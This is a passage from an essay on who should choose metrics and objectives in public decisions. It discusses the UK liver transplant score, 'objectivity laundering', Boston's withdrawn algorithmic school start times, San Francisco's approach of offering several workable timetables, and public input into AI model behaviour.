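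A change from benefit to need looks like a change of goal. If so, the old score could have been a good measure of the scheme's earlier goal, and better predictions would not have satisfied the critics. But the reviewers did not simply return to treating the sickest first. According to PSC Support, they recognized that the risk of death doesn't fully measure need. "Need" resembles "poverty" in Mongin's example, because people can agree on a patient's symptoms and life expectancy and still disagree about how badly off she is.

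The score has always settled who is first in line, as a defender of the constitutive view could point out, in the same way that the rules of chess settle who has won. Under the scheme, the patient with the highest score is entitled to the first offer, and no such entitlement existed before 2018. But the proposed appeals are based partly on the assumption that a patient whom the program has scored correctly might still deserve a higher place, and nobody could assume that if "deserves a higher place" meant "has a higher score".

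By December 2025 the review was complete and work was moving on to implementing its recommendations, according to Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*. Ian Rowe, one of the two people leading that work, co-wrote the study on age. PSC Support agreed with the reviewers that doctors still lacked validated tools for measuring quality of life in these patients. Better tools could show whether one patient's itching is worse than another's, but the people writing the new formula would still have to decide how many points two years of itching should be worth, compared with a one in ten chance of dying.

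## Who should choose the metric?

British patients could comment on the liver score, but NHS Blood and Transplant decides what goes into it. Whether this arrangement is good seems to depend on whether choosing a metric is value-neutral or defines the target.

If a metric measures a target that already exists, it makes sense to leave the choice to whoever can measure that target most accurately, usually experts. If choosing the metric creates the target, experts can't know the target beforehand, so the choice belongs to whoever has the authority to make it. If the metric completes a partly settled target, experts can rule out metrics that conflict with what people already want, and someone with authority can pick from the rest. The neutral-instrument view also involves a division of work, but under that view the client supplies the ends and the analyst does everything after that.

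All of these inferences need a further premise about who has a right to decide.

### Knowledge and the right to decide

A doctor may know that an operation is a patient's best option, but the patient is still entitled to refuse it. The philosopher David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that politics is similar, because a person can be right about what the public should do without being entitled to make the public do it. So even if experts can prove that kilometre 5 is the best site for the clinic, the residents may have a right to build at kilometre 1. Most people would limit that right when the burden falls mainly on somebody else, such as the household at kilometre 10.

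It also isn't obvious who the experts are. If the target is what the residents want, they know things about it that a statistician doesn't. A sleep researcher can estimate how much an early school start harms teenagers, but a parent knows better how it would affect her own mornings.

Authority to set a target doesn't have to be democratic either. Hardly anyone thinks a chess federation must hold a vote before changing how many points a win is worth, even though the change could decide who wins a tournament. Players who dislike the rule can enter other tournaments. People who live on the clinic road can't easily go elsewhere, and they have more to lose than a game, so they have a much stronger claim to be consulted.

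The division of labour that the completion view suggests also has a weakness, because someone has to decide which part of the target is settled. For example, an economist who treats the principle of transfers as settled overrules the students who rejected it.

### Objectivity laundering

People can only contest a choice if they know somebody made one. *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from Nguyen's 2026 book, describes how metrics hide choices. Somebody makes a value judgment about what counts as success or well-being, a lot of careful calculation follows, and the result looks like a plain fact. Nguyen compares this to laundering money through enough clean transactions to hide its source.

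A calculation can hide a value judgment. In 1948 the US National Park Service wanted to compare the costs and benefits of investing in its parks. It could estimate local businesses' profits fairly objectively, but it also needed a figure for the pleasure of visiting, and it used 12.5 cents per visitor per day. Nguyen's other example is the discount rate, which is how much less a future benefit counts than a present one. If a factory costs $1,000 today and returns $1,100 next year, it is worth building at a discount rate of 5 percent but not at 20 percent. Every comparison of present costs with future benefits uses some rate, and economists disagree on the right one.

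The other way, which Nguyen calls a bait and switch, is to replace a complicated quality with a simpler one that is objective. When he discussed this in a lecture, a student objected that fitness and health can be measured objectively by weight loss. Scales measure weight accurately, but the decision to let weight stand for health was a value judgment.

When officials present a value judgment as a finding, they are harder to hold accountable. Someone who loses out has to dispute their arithmetic, which may be faultless, instead of asking who made the judgment and why, and perhaps voting them out. In *The Limits of Data*, a 2024 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Nguyen quotes Theodore Porter's remark that quantification is "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". He also gives an example from Sina Fazelpour and David Danks, who study the ethics of AI, in which administrators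 chose measures such as graduation and dropout rates as the targets for software that predicts student success. Students might have preferred to include mental health or friendships, but they could easily have assumed that the software tracked success itself.

Nguyen thinks concepts like health have no single correct measure, because what counts as healthy depends partly on what a person wants to do with her body. Someone who holds the measurement view may disagree but still have a reason to oppose laundering. Even if there is a correct discount rate, officials who hide that they picked one make it harder to check whether they picked correctly.

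### The case for metrics set by experts

Fixed measures also protect people from officials' discretion. American states commonly use a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent to define drunk driving. Some drivers are impaired below that level and others are not impaired above it, but anyone with a breathalyser will get about the same result, whoever the driver is. Nguyen accepts this benefit and calls the demand for public data a powerful tool against bias and corruption.

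A stated rule is also harder to lobby against case by case. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) point out in *From School Buses to Start Times* that when a school district changes its timetable one school at a time, the best-connected schools may benefit most. And a published formula is open to inspection. Critics of the British liver score could show how the five-year limit affected younger patients because they knew about it. The private judgments of doctors at each transplant centre would have been much harder to examine.

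These are good reasons to have a fixed, public metric, but weaker reasons to let experts choose it, since a formula that voters approved would be just as consistent and easy to inspect. Lobbyists may also turn to the people who write the formula. The best argument for giving experts a large role is that they can work out what a formula will do before it takes effect. Experts did this very well in Boston, but the city still abandoned the result.

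### Boston's school start times

In 1990 Boston divided its public schools into three groups, which opened at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30 so that one bus could serve several schools each morning. The groups were supposed to trade times every five years, but the city never enforced this, and most schools kept their original times. By 2017 about three-quarters of high school students started before 8:00, although paediatricians recommend 8:30 or later for teenagers. A third of elementary pupils finished after 4:00, which could mean going home in the dark. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later.

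Staff drew up the bus routes by hand. The district held a contest for a better method, and Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won. Their program needed 530 buses instead of 650. The district took 50 buses off the road in the first year and saved almost $5 million, while the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

Choosing start times was a harder problem because each school's time affects which buses the others can use. Bertsimas and colleagues represented every objective with two kinds of cost. If school S starts at time t_S, the program looks for the set of times that minimizes

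Σ c(S, t_S) + Σ c(S, t_S, S′, t_S′)

The first sum runs over schools, and c(S, t_S) is how undesirable start time t_S is for school S. For a high school, it could be the number of students who would start before 8:00. The second sum runs over pairs of schools and includes things like how badly their bus trips fit together. Each cost is a weighted average of several objectives, and the weights represent policy makers' priorities.

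The district had asked families and staff what they wanted. According to Boston Public Schools' slides for the School Committee, *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff answered a survey, and more than 300 people attended 17 meetings. (The district also claimed in the slides to have engaged about 20,000 people, but that total seems to include more than 10,000 website views.) Times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but even within one large elementary school, every possible time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it.

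Satisfying these preferences would have been very expensive. Bertsimas and colleagues calculated that raising the community's average satisfaction by one point could take dozens of extra buses and tens of millions of dollars. The district therefore turned to broader goals that people seemed to share, and it wanted to pursue them equitably. It wanted more high school students to start after 8:00, fewer elementary pupils to finish after 4:00, priority for schools with many special education students, and lower transport costs to free money for classrooms.

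The law professor Ellen Goodman reports in The Regulatory Review's *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change* that officials considered another goal, "minimizing overall change in the system", and decided against it. Such a decision can change which timetable is optimal. Suppose a district has one bus, a high school with 600 students that starts at 7:30, and an elementary school with 400 pupils that starts at 8:30. The only alternative is to swap the two times. If the district counts only teenagers who start before 8:00, it gives disruption a weight of zero. The present timetable then scores 600 and the swap scores 0, so the swap is optimal. But the swap moves all 1,000 children's start times by an hour. If the district treats moving one child's start time as more than 0.6 times as bad as one teenager's early start, the present timetable is optimal.

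On 6 December 2017 the School Committee voted unanimously for a policy based on the chosen goals. Families saw the new timetable the next day. NBC Boston reported that 105 of the 125 schools would change their times. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 would fall from 74 to 6 percent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 percent. Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that the plan would free up to $18 million for classrooms. Seth Daniel reported that Judith Owens, director of sleep medicine at Boston Children's Hospital, praised the later high school starts.

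Many parents of younger children were furious. According to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017), 17 schools would open at least two hours earlier. One elementary school that had finished at 4:10 would finish at 1:55. A petition against the plan gathered thousands of signatures within days, and parents brought signs such as "Families over algorithms" to a committee meeting. By the following week, two committee members were rethinking their support, according to CommonWealth Beacon. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable, though the district kept the new bus routes.

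### What did the public reject?

Boston's families may have rejected the objective, or they may have objected to the way the district made the decision or to the upheaval it would cause. The right lesson depends on which is true, since a district can fix a bad process without changing its goals.

Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, had helped write a newspaper article that defended the algorithm and blamed the city's politics, but he came to favour the explanation based on process. After meeting the researchers, he wrote in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* (2018) that if people had understood what the program was optimizing for, they would have agreed that the new timetable was better on the whole. There is good evidence that many didn't understand. The survey asked parents how they felt about particular start times, but not how they weighed one school's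 gain against another's loss. In the Bay State Banner, parents and students working with the Boston Education Justice Alliance complained that nobody had asked whether they would accept earlier elementary starts in exchange for later high school ones.

But this evidence doesn't show that families would have accepted the exchange. Parents who supported later high school starts had agreed to a benefit without hearing its drawbacks, and some had a lasting objection to those drawbacks. A parent who works until 5:00 has to pay for more after-school care every year if school finishes at 1:55. At one Boston YMCA, care for two children already cost more than $700 a month. More notice would help that parent find a place, but she would still have to pay for it.

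Chang himself blamed the upheaval. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he defended the goals but admitted that the changes had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". WBUR found that many upset parents supported the changes for high schools but couldn't see why their own schools' start times had to move so far. According to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, proposed that no school's start time should move by more than an hour from one year to the next.

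Disruption seems to be the best single explanation, and it also explains why the bus routes survived. They saved money without lengthening the average child's journey, so few families had a reason to complain. But officials had considered making stability an objective and left it out. Families who thought stability mattered were therefore rejecting the objective as the district had written it, even if they agreed with every goal on the list. So it is misleading to say that the public accepted the objective and rejected only the disruption.

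Bertsimas and colleagues replied that they could add these "legitimate concerns" to the model as further objectives. They could add Wu's limit, which is easy to write as a constraint, but some complaints don't fit into a formula. In *BPS Parent*, Karp, a parent, quoted a saying he had learned from a local activist: "You can't get to a good place in a bad way." He could have objected, without contradicting himself, even if the program had produced the timetable he wanted.

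The families also disagreed with the district about what would be fair. Only 10 percent of white elementary pupils started before 8:00, compared with 31 percent of Black pupils and 27 percent of Latino pupils, according to WGBH (2017). The plan would have made the groups equal by giving all of them more early starts, with just under half of each group starting before 8:00. Goodman gives a more favourable figure in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*. Among pupils of all ages, about 54 percent of each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, and no group had come close to that before. The local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, judged fairness by the effect on parents. It opposed the plan because parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with fixed hours, so the same change would be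 harder for them.

The public's overall opinion is hard to determine. The researchers showed Ito a photograph of the protesters, who were nearly all white, although about 15 percent of families in the school system were white. Families who were pleased with the plan had less reason to protest. The survey was also somewhat unrepresentative, because schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates.

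Boston's school district listed its goals and the School Committee voted on them in public, so this was not a clear case of objectivity laundering. But in a chart comparing possible timetables, Bertsimas and colleagues label the one the district chose "Optimal", and they conclude that algorithms let leaders decide by "an objective standard agreed upon by the community". The standard was objective in that anyone could check whether a timetable met it. The School Committee had agreed to it, but it became clear over the next two weeks that much of the community had not.

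### Publishing several optima

Officials could share the choice by showing people several good options instead of one. Bertsimas and colleagues had explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for the district, but families saw only the final timetable. In September 2018, nine months after the plan collapsed, The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* included a simulation that let readers change the priorities. Ito thought the simulation would have been extremely useful from the start.

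Two of the Boston researchers used this idea in San Francisco, where a new state law required later starts. As Delarue explains in an article by UVA Darden, the business school where he now works, they looked for thousands of timetables that were good enough and that the bus budget could cover, instead of the single best one. A simpler estimate of transport costs cut the computing time from 30 minutes to less than a minute. Officials could then tick boxes in a spreadsheet to add requirements and see which timetables were left. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, a study of the project by Delarue, Zhen Lian and Sébastien Martin, reports that the district changed the times of all 133 schools in 2021 and saves more than $5 million a year.

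INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority of respondents in a later survey of elementary school families and staff approved of the changes. Georgia Tech's *Surprise?* (2023), a student's analysis of 6,304 responses, found an average satisfaction of 3.26 out of 5. The average was 4.09 among parents who got their first choice of time, 2.73 among those who got their second, and 1.84 among those who got their third. So even in a successful reform, people mostly judged the timetable by how it affected them.

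San Francisco's success doesn't prove that the interactive tool made the difference. The law gave the district a reason to act that Boston lacked, though a Massachusetts bill, *An Act relative to school start times* (2025), would set an earliest start time for high schools there too. Many San Francisco families' routines had also already broken down while schools taught online during the pandemic. The tool let officials, who already had authority, see what they were choosing, which is valuable, but it didn't give parents or anyone else a share in the choice.

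Whoever prepares a set of options keeps a good deal of control. If Boston had published a hundred timetables that all ignored disruption, families might have found none that kept their mornings roughly as they were.

### Citizens' panels and joint design

Ito suggests deliberative polling, in which a statistically representative group of residents spends several days discussing the goals of a policy. This would correct for the fact that people who protest or answer surveys differ from everyone else. Members would also have time to learn that later high school starts meant earlier elementary ones, which few Boston parents had understood. But their neighbours would not have studied the issue, and may be just as surprised by the result as Boston's parents were. A panel that discussed only goals might also repeat the School Committee's mistake of approving a list that sounded reasonable before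 seeing what it led to. The panel would do better to look at actual timetables and then revisit the goals.

Alexandrova, whose work on well-being supports the completion view, goes further and wants the people affected to help design the measure. She and Mark Fabian, who studies public policy, make this case in *Democratising Measurement* (2022). They argue that when research on something like well-being will guide public policy, the responsible course is to settle the word's meaning through a legitimate political process that includes everyone with a stake, rather than treat it as a technical term or let researchers settle it among themselves. They tried this with Turn2us, a British charity that helps people in financial hardship, working with it to define what it means for such people to thrive.

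Joint design suits the completion view well because each participant contributes something different. People who have been poor know which losses hurt most, and researchers know which questions give reliable answers. But joint design is slow and usually involves few people, so somebody has to decide who takes part. It also gives up some of the consistency that makes expert-set metrics attractive. If every charity designs its own measure of thriving with its own clients, nobody can use the results to compare charities. That may not matter much to a charity that mainly wants to know whether it is helping, but a government dividing money between charities would want the comparison.

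### Public input into AI systems

AI companies face the same question on a much larger scale, because a few employees can set the goals of a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from different countries how its models should behave. Participants read prompts on which people's values differ, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared the results with its Model Spec, which describes how its models are meant to behave, and reported that participants largely agreed with it. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some of the changes their answers suggested and rejected or postponed others.

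This design avoids one weakness of Boston's survey because people judged actual responses and not just general aims. But agreement with the Model Spec doesn't show that people would have chosen it over a different document. OpenAI also picked the prompts and made the final decision on every change, so the participants only had an advisory role.

Another project gives San Francisco residents a more continuous role in drawing the zones that determine which schools children can attend. Districts usually ask people what they want before showing them any workable map, which limits their influence, according to Georgia Tech's *Optimization Meets Participation*. In the new method, residents say in ordinary language what they like or dislike about a map. A language model turns their comments into constraints, an optimization program draws a new map, and the residents respond again. According to an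 announcement for a University of Michigan talk on the project, the resulting zones were more diverse and closer to pupils' homes than existing benchmarks, and the method has supported preliminary discussions in the city.

Those results show that the program draws good maps by two common standards, but not that the maps reflect what residents meant. The method also records each person's preferences, and somebody still has to choose a voting rule to combine them. Translating the comments involves choices too. A parent who asks for schools "closer to home" might want a shorter average journey or a limit on the longest one, and she would need to check which one the language model had written down.
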